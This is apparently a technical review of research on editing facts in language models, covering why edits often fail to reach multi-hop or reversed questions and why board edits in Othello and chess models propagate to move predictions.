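An edit can fail to carry over to the reversed question even in a model trained to predict words from context on both sides. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this may happen in a masked diffusion model that can answer in both directions, if the edit is fitted to one key. The paper's editing method installs keys from both ends of the statement, which amounts to making two edits.

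How far an edit to one fact spreads to related facts depends partly on the model. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on a dataset of related facts. Some of the models developed a bilinear representation, in which a relation acts roughly like a matrix that connects the vectors of its two items. In these models, editing one fact also changed its reverse and other facts that depended on it. Models without this representation failed both at reversal and at carrying edits over to related facts. An edit that changes a fact in only one direction in one model may therefore change both directions in another.

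### Putting the new fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. Averaged over RippleEdits, this scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA 7B.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because each method was tested only on the questions that passed its own filter. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) tested every method on the same questions, using invented stories about people with ties to well-known places or organisations. For example, a model learns that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and has to name the currency of the country where he was born. A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly answered 91 percent of the underlying questions, such as what currency the United States uses. It got 63.1 percent of the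 two-hop questions right with the story in its prompt, 16.0 percent after a MEMIT edit and 12.0 percent after fine-tuning. Without the story, it scored 8.0 percent.

PropMEND edits weights, and it trains a second network to adjust each update so that the edited model also answers questions about the fact's consequences. It scored 64.0 percent, slightly above the prompt, so changing weights can spread a new fact to its consequences. But on entities and relations that the second network had not seen in training, PropMEND scored only 17.7 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for the prompt. The network had learned to spread edits mainly along relations from its training.

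Stating the new fact in the prompt doesn't always work better than editing the model's weights. In Zhao, Yang and colleagues' *RIPPLECOT* (2024), the "Imagine that" prompt scored 82.0 percent on RippleEdits with Vicuna-7B, compared with 68.7 for ROME. With the older GPT-J, it scored 26.1 percent, compared with 48.4 for ROME and 50.2 for MEMIT. Adding worked examples with written reasoning raised GPT-J's score to 47.5 percent. The method therefore needs a model that can use the information in its prompt.

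Like chain of thought, the prompt method also lets the model read the bridge entity's name as text, as in "Imagine that Prince's sibling is Nicholas Carminowe", instead of having to work it out internally. The method's success therefore doesn't show whether the old fact and its consequences shared parts in the weights.

### Copied answers and unknown consequences

Some tests let a model answer correctly by repeating the edit. In an example from MQuAKE that appears in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), one edit makes Lou Pearlman a citizen of India and another makes Taloga the capital of India. The model is then asked for the capital of Pearlman's country. A model that has only become more likely to output "Taloga" after the word "capital" will answer correctly.

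MQuAKE edits every fact in the chain in 3,688 of its 9,218 counterfactual cases (40 percent), so the final answer must appear in one of the edits. The answer also appears there in cases like WALL-E's, where MQuAKE edits the last fact but leaves another unchanged. When a method puts the edits in the prompt, these questions test reading more than they test the use of stored facts.

Liu and colleagues found that nearly a third of their RippleEdits test answers appeared in the edit, so they scored those questions separately. Fine-tuning all the weights of a small Llama model raised its accuracy on answers it could copy from 11.6 to 76.0 percent, but lowered its accuracy on the remaining questions about consequences from 9.2 to 7.8 percent. A combined score would have made fine-tuning seem effective at spreading an edit to its consequences.

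A model may also fail because it never knew another fact that the consequence depends on. If it can't name Keir Starmer's siblings, it can't name the siblings of the British prime minister after learning that Starmer holds the office. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by removing questions that depend on unknown facts, but they also remove failed edits, so different methods are tested on different questions. Liu and colleagues removed nothing, so they tested all methods on the same questions, but many were about obscure people. That obscurity helps explain why even the prompt reached only 22.4 percent on answers that the small Llama model couldn't copy. A fairer design would keep only questions that depend on facts the unedited model knows, and compare methods only on edits that succeeded for all of them.

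### With or without written steps

In the MQuAKE results, chain of thought made almost no difference to the unedited GPT-J but raised the score of the ROME-edited model from 7.4 to 19.9 percent. Some of the failures without chain of thought were therefore failures to combine facts that the edited model could recall. The score without chain of thought bears on latent composition, while the score with it is closer to a test of whether the model recalls the edited fact when it writes out the relevant name.

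A written chain can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduces a stricter measure that counts an answer only if every intermediate step is also right. A model that wrote the wrong employer for WALL-E's creator and still said "Beijing" would get no credit.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates several of these causes. It divides two-hop questions from MQuAKE into 240 in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. For each question, it tests the model on the edited fact in a new wording, the unedited fact and the combined question. If the model gets both single facts right but the combined question wrong, the edit has succeeded and the other fact is intact, so the failure lies in combining them. When the edited fact comes second, the answer is the edit's new object, so a model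 that answers correctly may only be copying it. Ruling this out requires checking that the edit hasn't made that name more probable in unrelated questions.

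## Deciding whether non-compositional storage is why edits do not propagate

Suppose an edit changes the country where gelato originated from Italy to Portugal. If asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, the model should now answer "Lisbon". In an example from Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Qwen2.5-7B still answers "Rome" after fine-tuning on the new fact. At least four things could cause such a failure, and each makes its own prediction:

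- The model stores the two-hop answer separately, so the edit never touched it. It should then keep answering "Rome" even if researchers replace its internal vector for gelato's country with one for Portugal. If the answer changes to "Lisbon", the model can't be relying only on a separate entry.
- The edit is in a layer that the second lookup can't use. This mainly affects edits to the second fact, such as a new capital for Portugal, because the model must first work out which country the question means. Putting the same edit in later layers should then help. If depth makes no difference, this explanation is wrong.
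- The edit has the wrong form. It makes the model output "Portugal" but doesn't produce the vector from which later layers look up Portugal's capital. Supplying that vector should restore the answer. If the vector is already right and the answer is still wrong, form isn't the problem.
- The edit changes weights that the related question doesn't use. Edits should then spread only between facts that depend on the same weights, and increasing the overlap should increase the spread. If edits spread just as well without overlap, this explanation is wrong.

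People who cite failed edits as evidence of non-compositional storage usually mean separate storage. But an edit in the wrong form also falls short of compositional storage, because the next lookup can't use its result as input. The explanation based on weights overlaps with the others, because a separate entry or a second copy in a later layer would also use different weights.

### Copying an edit into later layers

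*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tests the same ROME edit at different depths in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The middle columns of the table show how often the model answered two-hop questions correctly. The last column, from a separate set of 100 edits, shows how often the model still preferred the original answer for similar subjects that the edit should have left alone.

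| Edited layers | Edited fact first | Edited fact second | Similar subjects unaffected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 20 | 27.5% | 6.4% | 60.8% |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4% | 16.2% | 38.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The single-layer results match the prediction. Early edits work better when the edited fact comes first, and late edits work better when it comes second. The raw scores understate the second effect because late edits hold up less well under rewording. When the edited fact came second, the model recalled it in a new wording 79.7 percent of the time after an edit at layer 5, but only 28.1 percent after an edit at layer 20. Dividing the two-hop scores by these recall rates gives about 5 percent at layer 5 and 36 percent at layer 20.

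Copying the edit into six layers raised the average of the two scores from 16.1 to 31.6 percent. The whole gain came from questions where the edited fact comes second, whose correct answer is the name that the edit inserted. With six copies, the model also preferred that name for about 83 percent of similar subjects, where it was wrong. Much of the 39.8 percent may therefore come from the model producing the inserted name almost regardless of the question.

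Editing only layers 5 and 20 is a cleaner test. If the fact merely lacked a late copy, editing both layers should have combined the best scores of the two single edits, about 28 and 10 percent, but the second score was only 6.4 percent. Damage from the double edit may explain the shortfall, since the model recalled the unedited first fact 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent after editing layer 20 alone.

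Even if a late copy is in the right layer, the model may not retrieve it when it has to infer the subject, because ROME ties the new fact to the subject's written name.

The study also found a different problem when the edited fact comes first. When the researchers removed the bridge entity's name from the model's possible outputs, the number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121 after an edit at layer 5, but only from 121 to 125 for the unedited model. So the edited model often had the right answer available but produced the newly inserted name instead, and the edit coming too late can't explain that error.

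### Editing the layers where the second lookup happens

Two methods look for the layers that perform the second lookup and edit them directly. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on GPT-J and found that, at the last word of a question, the bridge entity was most readable in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. They changed the activation at that word to suppress the bridge entity's name while disturbing other words as little as possible. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the right answer, but suppressing an irrelevant word did not. When a question named the subject outright, the answer depended little on the subject information at the last word.

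Their method, IFMET, makes an ordinary edit in early layers and then a second edit in deeper ones. The second edit uses a prompt that describes the subject without naming it. To make Hartford the capital of Spain, for example, it can use a sentence about the capital of the country where Picasso held citizenship. They report that IFMET does much better on multi-hop questions than earlier methods. This is a sensible repair, but it changes both the depth of the edit and the vector to which the new fact is attached, so its success can't show which change mattered.

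Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, study individual neurons. In their account, the bridge entity activates "query" neurons, which activate "value" neurons, usually one or two layers later, that hold information about the answer. When they disabled the 100 most important query neurons in layer 16 of GPT-J, performance on two-hop questions fell by 46.2 percent, and when they did the same in layer 18, it fell by 61.9 percent. Their editing method changes both the layers with query neurons and the layers with value neurons.

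The tests of ACE used only questions that the unedited models nearly always answered correctly. After edits, ACE averaged 46.5 percent on GPT-J and 58.2 percent on Qwen3-8B, compared with 35.0 and 28.8 percent for ROME. However, ROME's edits often failed even on the direct question, succeeding 64.2 percent of the time on GPT-J and 51.8 percent on Qwen3-8B, whereas ACE's succeeded over 99 percent of the time on both. Part of ACE's advantage therefore comes from its higher success rate on the direct question rather than from combining facts.

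The test of individual layers has the same flaw. Leaving out the two most important value layers cut ACE's average on Qwen3-8B to 34.7 percent, but direct recall of the edits also fell, from 99.4 to 71.9 percent. The paper also places GPT-J's value layers at 28 to 30, but that model's layers are numbered 0 to 27. ACE is thus weak evidence about where edits need to go.

### A word to say or an entity to read

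Shi argues that the second lookup works and that fine-tuning writes the new fact in a form that lookup can't use. The main experiment covers 213 two-hop questions in which the edited fact comes first and the second fact is unchanged. Shi made each edit separately in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B by training a small set of added weights in every layer.

After fine-tuning, all three models recalled at least 97 percent of the new facts but answered only 30 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. Before the edits, they had correctly answered 51 to 54 percent of the corresponding questions about the original facts. In 25 to 56 percent of the errors, depending on the model and the training method, the model named the new bridge entity itself, such as answering "England" when asked for the head of state of the country where a band originated. GPT-J made the same kind of error after ROME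 edits.

To test the form explanation, Shi recorded the original model's vector for "Portugal" in the sentence "This is about Portugal" and inserted it into the edited model at the end of the phrase that describes the country, changing nothing else. On Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from between 21 and 28 percent, depending on the editing method, to 54 or 55 percent. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. Accuracy rose less on the other two models, to between 35 and 51 percent.

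This result is hard to explain if the model stores each two-hop answer as a separate entry. The edited model had no stored statement that the capital of gelato's country is Lisbon, yet it could find the answer once it had a suitable vector for Portugal. But because the experiment supplies that vector from outside, it shows that the second lookup is available without showing that the unedited model used it to answer the original question.

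Shi then built an editing method, LEGIBLE, that trains the model to produce the suitable vector itself. It adds this term to the usual fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d)$ is the edited model's vector at layer $t$ after a description $d$, such as "gelato's country of origin", and $e_t$ is the original model's vector at the same layer when given "Portugal". The term is zero when the two vectors are equal. Another term keeps the vectors for other subjects of the same relation unchanged. The training includes no two-hop questions and no mention of Portugal's capital.

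LEGIBLE answered 71, 62 and 63 percent of the questions on the three models, more than the models had managed with their original facts. In a control, Shi kept the layer, weighting and descriptions the same but changed the target vector:

| Target for the description's vector | Accuracy across the three models |
| --- | --- |
| The model's vector when it reads the new entity | 62–71% |
| The vector that makes the model output the entity's name | 22–23% |
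| The entity's input vector, before any layer has run | 25–27% |
| The model's vector when it reads an unrelated entity | 15–23% |

Balesni and colleagues tried two rewards for identifying Russ's spouse inside Llama, and neither helped. The control may explain why, since the rewards correspond to the second and third targets in the table, which don't work here either. On the same group's questions about invented people and real entities, LEGIBLE raised Llama's accuracy from 17 percent after fine-tuning to 49 percent. The ceiling was about 67 percent, Llama's score when the question named the real entity.

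The results come from one researcher testing his own method, and the scoring is generous. An answer counts if the right name appears anywhere in a short output, in response to either of two versions of the question. Under a stricter rule that rejects outputs naming the bridge entity or the old answer, LEGIBLE still scores far higher than fine-tuning, at 45 to 53 percent compared with 11 to 21 percent. LEGIBLE also does about as well on questions that use none of the descriptions from its training.

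The form problem may extend to facts from pretraining. Shi took facts that Qwen2.5 already knew and rewrote them with LEGIBLE, adding no information. Accuracy on two-hop questions with new second facts rose from 75 to 89 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57 percent. But rewriting 120 facts of one relation barely changed the model's performance on the others, so this model seems to need each fact put into a usable form separately.

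### Predicting where an edit spreads

If the gradients for two answers are similar, the answers depend on similar weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured this similarity as

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\bigr)$$

where $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for the edited fact, $q_y$ and $a_y$ are those for a related fact, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. They made ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B and compared this number with how well each edit carried over to the related fact. The correlation was as high as 0.85.

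Gradient similarity also predicted where an edit spread wrongly. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the statement and its negation had very similar gradients. When asked what language he speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria", which had a higher gradient similarity than "Arabic". By contrast, edits made in English or Chinese hardly carried over to the other language in the bilingual model Baichuan, and the gradient similarity across languages was close to zero.

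These errors suggest that edits spread along shared weights whether or not the facts are logically related. But some connection between gradients and spread is unavoidable. If a small training step moves the weights by $\eta \nabla P(x)$, it changes the probability of a related answer by about

$$\Delta P(y) \approx \eta\, \nabla P(x) \cdot \nabla P(y)$$

When an edit is a small gradient step, facts with similar gradients must move together. ROME and MEMIT work differently, so the correlation is an empirical finding for them, but it doesn't explain why the gradients of two related facts differ. Separate storage, a second copy in another layer and a different internal form could all produce low similarity. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal effect. Their data fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits, and this clustering alone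 could raise the correlation.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J and compared the keys of the edited fact with those of its neighbours. Edits carried over best when the keys were moderately similar. Very similar keys could make the results worse when the facts needed different new answers. Facts that should have stayed the same were damaged more when their keys were more similar to the edited fact's, and when many such facts were close together. On average, the methods updated 63 percent of the facts that should have changed but also broke 65 percent of those that shouldn't have. These results are also correlational.

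### Training an update to carry its consequences

Some methods do make edits propagate, but it is hard to tell whether the model now combines the new fact with others it knows or has learned the consequences as separate facts.

When PropMEND's second network makes an edit, it receives only the new fact, not its consequences. But its training includes questions about the consequences of similar edits, covering 189 real entities and 38 relations. Liu and colleagues enlarged this network from 163 million to 3.4 billion parameters and increased its training examples from 4,000 to 30,000. Accuracy rose from 64.0 to 98.5 percent on entities and relations that appeared in training. When neither had appeared, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 17.8 percent, even though the edited model answered 84.0 percent of the underlying single questions.

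If the editing network had learned to write facts in a form that the model's own second lookup could use, the method should have worked with any second fact stored in the model. The results suggest that the network mostly writes in consequences it has learned to predict. It has 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it edits, so it could easily store which currency goes with which country. It may also have learned something more general, because the method scored about 42 percent when only the entities or only the relations were unfamiliar, compared with 7 to 11 percent for the unedited model.

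A second edit could show whether the model combines facts or has stored their consequence. After using PropMEND to teach the model that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, researchers could edit the model again to give the United States a different currency, then ask which currency his birth country uses. A model that combines the facts should give the new currency, whereas one that stored the consequence should still answer "dollar".

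*CaKE* (2025) trains the model on practice questions generated for each edit. It reports gains for chains of different lengths and for edits at any position in the chain, even when the practice includes only two-hop questions. In one case, where the edit made Eddie Mathews a British citizen, the bridge entity "United Kingdom" scored much higher inside the network than after AlphaEdit or MEMIT. But on Shi's 213 questions, CaKE did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and Shi found that its gains came entirely from questions whose answers were already in its training text. The two findings are compatible because a high score for "United Kingdom" shows that the model is ready to output the name, but doesn't show that later layers can look up its capital.

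The most ambitious approach is to train a model on many generated documents that treat the new fact as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, to teach Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested indirect consequences by asking, for example, about safety procedures in commercial bakeries and for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The trained models usually answered in line with the false fact, except when it flatly contradicted basic knowledge. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests.

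The documents all come from a long description of a world in which the fact is true, and that description includes some of the fact's implications, so an answer about bakery safety could repeat something from training. This is less likely for the budget estimates, which are several steps removed from the fact. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the models could write out their reasoning, so these results aren't evidence about latent composition.

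Having the consequences in the training data isn't enough to explain the success. Slocum and colleagues also converted every clause of the description into a separate AlphaEdit edit, and the result was still poor. Fine-tuning on paraphrases of the description worked less well than training on varied documents. Varied documents may help the model store the fact in a more usable form, or they may just contain more of its consequences. Testing only consequences that never appear in the documents would help distinguish these explanations.

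### Editing facts in questions the model already composes

The most informative experiment would start with two-hop questions that the unedited model demonstrably composes. Researchers would need to check that the model answers correctly and that replacing the bridge entity's vector changes the answer to match, because a correct answer alone could come from a shortcut or a separate entry. They would then edit the first fact, so that the new two-hop answer does not appear in the edit itself. After confirming that the edit works on the direct question, they would ask the two-hop question again.

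If the model gives the new answer, the edit has propagated by composition. If it gives the old answer even though its vector for the bridge now represents the new entity, the old answer is probably stored as a separate entry. If the vector still represents the old entity, the edit itself is at fault.

No study appears to have done all of this. ACE uses only test questions that the unedited model answers correctly, but its prompts include worked examples and written reasoning. Shi comes closest, counting only questions whose original version the unedited model answered correctly without written steps. The table shows how many of these questions the model still answered correctly after an edit to the first fact.

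| Editing method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 37% | 35% | 37% |
| CaKE | 32% | 38% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 61% | 60% | 66% |
| LEGIBLE | 81% | 68% | 78% |

If the models could only recall each answer separately, their answers to these questions should almost never have reflected the edit, except by luck. AlphaEdit's scores are too high for luck, and the method adds nothing about the second fact. So for most of these questions, the models can combine the edited fact with one they already had.

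Fine-tuning gives a much less certain result. The right answer to 31 of the 213 questions appeared in the fine-tuning text, for instance in the name "University of Paris". Without those questions, fine-tuning's accuracy falls from 30 percent to between 20 and 22 percent. That is close to what the models scored when Shi gave them the vector of a wrong entity.

The comparison has an important gap because Shi selected questions by their answers and didn't check how the unedited model reached them. A model could have stored "Rome" directly as the capital of gelato's country and still compute "Lisbon" after an edit that makes the new route strong enough. The table therefore shows how often models can compose after an edit, but not how often they did so before it.

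### How much each cause explains

The answer depends on which fact the researchers edited. Shi separated the two cases for AlphaEdit:

| Only edited fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 58% | 30% | 39% |
| Second | 9% | 6% | 12% |

When the edited fact comes first, the form of the edit explains most of the failure after fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5, supplying the right vector raised accuracy from at most 28 percent to about 55 percent. The same replacement in the unedited model gave 68 percent, which is a reasonable estimate of the best an edit could achieve. Form therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap between 28 and 68 percent. This evidence comes from a single study, and the effect was weaker on the other models.

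When the edited fact is the second hop, an edit tied to early layers and to the subject's written name almost always fails. Depth is part of the reason, since the same ROME edit in GPT-J worked more than twice as often at layer 20 as at layer 5. Even at layer 20 it worked only 10 percent of the time, and higher scores came with severe damage to other facts. The inferred subject may also fail to trigger the edit, but no experiment has separated this from the effect of depth. Fine-tuning all the layers scored 81 to 89 percent on questions that end in the inserted answer, though this probably includes a good deal of copying. Afterwards, the models correctly answered only 26 to 42 percent of the questions they had previously got right about other subjects of the same relation.

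Of the questions that the unedited models answered correctly, 34 to 40 percent never follow an edit made with AlphaEdit, and 19 to 32 percent never follow one made with LEGIBLE. Separate storage could explain all of these failures or far fewer, because failures caused by imperfect edits would look the same. It could also affect more questions than these if some edits overrode stored answers. No experiment has yet found a case where the bridge entity's vector was right and the second fact was intact, but the old answer persisted solely because it was stored separately.

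This evidence doesn't separate the effect of shared weights from the effects of the other three causes. In the most favourable setting that Qin and colleagues tested, gradient similarity had a correlation of 0.85 with how well edits spread, so it accounts for about 72 percent of the variation. But the other three causes would all affect gradient similarity too.

These estimates apply only to two-hop questions. For reversed questions, separate entries remain a more plausible explanation, because even models trained to answer in both directions seem to store each direction separately.

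## Why an edited board position carries through to a game model's moves

Edits to models trained on board games usually carry through to their consequences, unlike most edits to facts in language models. Researchers can change one square of the board that such a network represents internally, and its predicted moves then change to fit the new position. Unlike ROME, which edits weights, this method changes only the network's activations during a single game. But it shows how an edit can propagate in a network that computes consequences from shared parts.

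### Models that see only lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Finding the legal moves therefore requires knowing the current colour of discs across the board, and a disc may have changed colour several times since a player placed it.

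Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello games. Its input is a list of squares such as "E3, F3, F4". The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The training data doesn't include the board, the rules or a list of which squares are neighbours. The main training set had 20 million games of random legal moves, so the model had no strategy to learn.

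The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another one without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent on sequences it had never seen. This second model may have met some of the same positions through other move sequences, but its input contains only moves, not board positions.

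### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board state (which piece stands on which square) from the model's activations. The best probe, a small neural network, misclassified 1.7 percent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2 percent when applied to an untrained network, which preserves some information about the moves even with random weights.

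A probe of this kind can do some computation of its own, so a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, would be better evidence. Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the labels were the problem. A linear probe was right about 75 percent of the time when squares were labelled black, white or empty, and up to 99.6 percent of the time when they were labelled mine, yours or empty from the point of view of the player about to move.

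The new labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for Black and White in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move. A probe would have to reverse its answer on every other move to convert "mine" into "black", and a linear probe can't do that.

Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because discs never leave the board and the list of moves already shows which squares are occupied. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the linear probe with a predictor that ignores flips in disc colour, and finds that the probe achieves 92 percent of the possible improvement over that predictor. The activations must therefore include the results of the flips.

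The board state may itself be built from shared parts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced the 192 separate directions of a linear probe (64 squares times three options) with a score of the form

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

where $r_s$ is a vector for the square, $f_c$ is a vector for the option (mine, yours or empty) and $B$ is a matrix computed from the activations. This probe was 99 percent accurate. That is less surprising than it sounds. Only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so with 64 numbers per square and two per option the formula can reproduce any set of linear probes. The real evidence for shared parts is that 52 numbers per square were enough, a modest saving, and that the learned square vectors reflect the board's rows and columns.

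### Flipping one disc

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board state to choose moves. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one disc switched to a different colour, then let the network finish its prediction.

In this example, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. At the start, Black has D4 and E5, and White has D5 and E4. Black opens with E3, which traps the disc on E4 and turns it black. Suppose a researcher then edits the network's activations so that E4 is white again. The network's input is still just the move "E3". The table shows how the edit affects White's options.

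| White's move | Discs along the line that decides it | Before the edit | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | D4, E4 | Illegal | Legal |
| D3 | D4, D5 | Legal | Legal |
| E2 | E3, E4, E5 | Illegal | Legal |
| E6 | E5, E4, E3 | Illegal | Legal |
| F3 | E4, D5 | Legal | Illegal |
| F5 | E5, D5 | Legal | Legal |

The edit changes only the colour of E4 and doesn't specify any moves. To produce the correct new list, the network has to compute four changes from that one disc and keep D3 and F5, because their lines don't pass through E4. A model that stored a separate list of legal moves for each sequence would still give D3, F3 and F5.

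The network can't have memorised the new list from training either, because no legal game reaches the edited position. Black's first move always flips exactly one disc, which leaves four black discs and one white, but the edited position has three black and two white.

Li and colleagues ran 1,000 edits that led to reachable positions and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. For each, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves in the edited position and counted the squares wrongly included or left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edit.

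Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. Their edits left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once and still found almost no errors, but they searched for the best edit strength separately for each test case, so their result is a best case.

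A disc's colour is like a basic fact in a language model, and a move's legality follows from several such facts. The network computes that legality when it predicts a move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as two steps, in which the model first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

### Chess games played by people

Random Othello games are artificial training data, and Nanda and colleagues had poor results with a model trained on games played by people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset of about 133,000 games was too small. He trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, written in standard notation and processed one character at a time.

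His 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. Linear probes identified which of 13 possible states a square was in with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent for probes on an untrained network. These results are consistent with his suspicion about the size of the dataset, though chess and Othello differ in other ways.

To test edits, Karvonen removed the piece that the model was about to move from the model's activations. He then sampled five moves from the model and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0 percent were legal, compared with 40.5 percent when he left the activations alone.

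Much of that gain requires little recomputation. The unedited model scored badly mainly because it kept moving the missing piece, so the edited model could do much better just by moving something else. Karvonen's other figures are better evidence of recomputation. On the edited board, 92.0 percent of the edited model's moves were legal, but only 85.4 percent were legal on the original board. At least 6.6 percent of its moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, as when a queen moves onto the missing piece's square. An edit that only suppressed that piece's moves would not have produced these.

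In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer chess model on 94 million Lichess games. They report an 88 percent success rate for edits, based on the probability the model assigned to legal moves.

### Why the training games favour a shared board

A model trained on random Othello games does best when it gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move none. After Black opens with E3, White has three legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 1/3 and has an average loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Suppose another model has lost track of E4 and divides its prediction equally between the two lists in the table. It gives D3 and F5 a probability of about 0.27 each and F3 about 0.17, and wastes the rest on illegal moves. Its average loss is

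$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\left(2\ln 0.267 + \ln 0.167\right) \approx 1.48$$

Leaving one disc out of the model's board representation therefore makes a single prediction worse by about 0.38. The disc stays on the actual board for the rest of the game, so the same error may also worsen the model's predictions for many later moves.

A table of sequences would avoid this problem only if it were large enough. Black has four opening moves, and White then has three replies. Even with only three choices at each turn, there would be about 3.5 billion ways to play the first 20 moves, compared with 20 million games in the training set, so most new games soon depart from the sequences the model has seen. The training games alone require up to 1.2 billion predictions, since each has up to 60 moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the network has 25.3 million parameters. At the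 earlier estimate of two bits of stored facts per parameter, the network could store about 50 million bits, far too few for an entry per sequence.

Different orders of moves can also lead to the same position. "E3, F3, F4" and "F4, F3, E3" both leave Black with D4, E3, E4, E5 and F4, and White with D5 and F3, so White's legal moves are D3 and F5 either way. If the network forms the same internal state for both sequences, whatever it learns from one also improves its predictions after the other. Davis and colleagues report that their chess model's activations do not depend on how a position was reached, although Cao and colleagues cite evidence that an Othello model trained on championship games is less consistent.

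The rules are the same in every game. Nearly every square is played in nearly every game, so for each of these squares the model gets close to 20 million examples of when a move there is legal. A procedure that checks lines of discs helps the model predict moves in all of these examples.

These pressures make a shared board likely but not necessary. The loss depends only on the predicted moves, so a network could in principle work out whether each square is legal directly from the list of moves. Using a board takes less computation because the network can determine a disc's colour once and use that result for every line through the disc.

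The amount of training data also matters. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), a GPT-2 model made illegal moves 49.2 percent of the time after training on 2,000 random games, 10.4 percent after 2 million, and less than 0.1 percent after the full set. These figures measure legal play, not whether the model represents a board, but they show that even a game with simple rules and an eight-by-eight board takes millions of examples to learn well.

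### What ordinary text leaves untested

A text corpus may contain only a few sentences stating that Hay was born in Showing, all with Hay's name first, and none that mention the birthplace of Russ's spouse. A model that can recall the birthplace only after reading "Hay" predicts all those sentences correctly. Storing the fact in a form that also works in reverse, or as the second step of a two-hop question, would not lower its loss on them. In Othello, by contrast, the colour of a single disc can determine whether several moves are legal at once, and the legality of later moves repeatedly depends on that colour along different lines of the board.

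The contrast is weaker for well-known facts, because many documents rely on them without stating them. For obscure facts, it fits the behaviour of the small transformers that could use a fact as a second step only if they had used it that way in training.

If this explanation is right, game models should also stop tracking parts of the board that no longer affect their predictions. Nanda and colleagues' results hint at this, because their probes became less accurate late in the game, when simpler cues may be enough to find legal moves. The researchers point out that late positions might instead be too hard for the network to compute.

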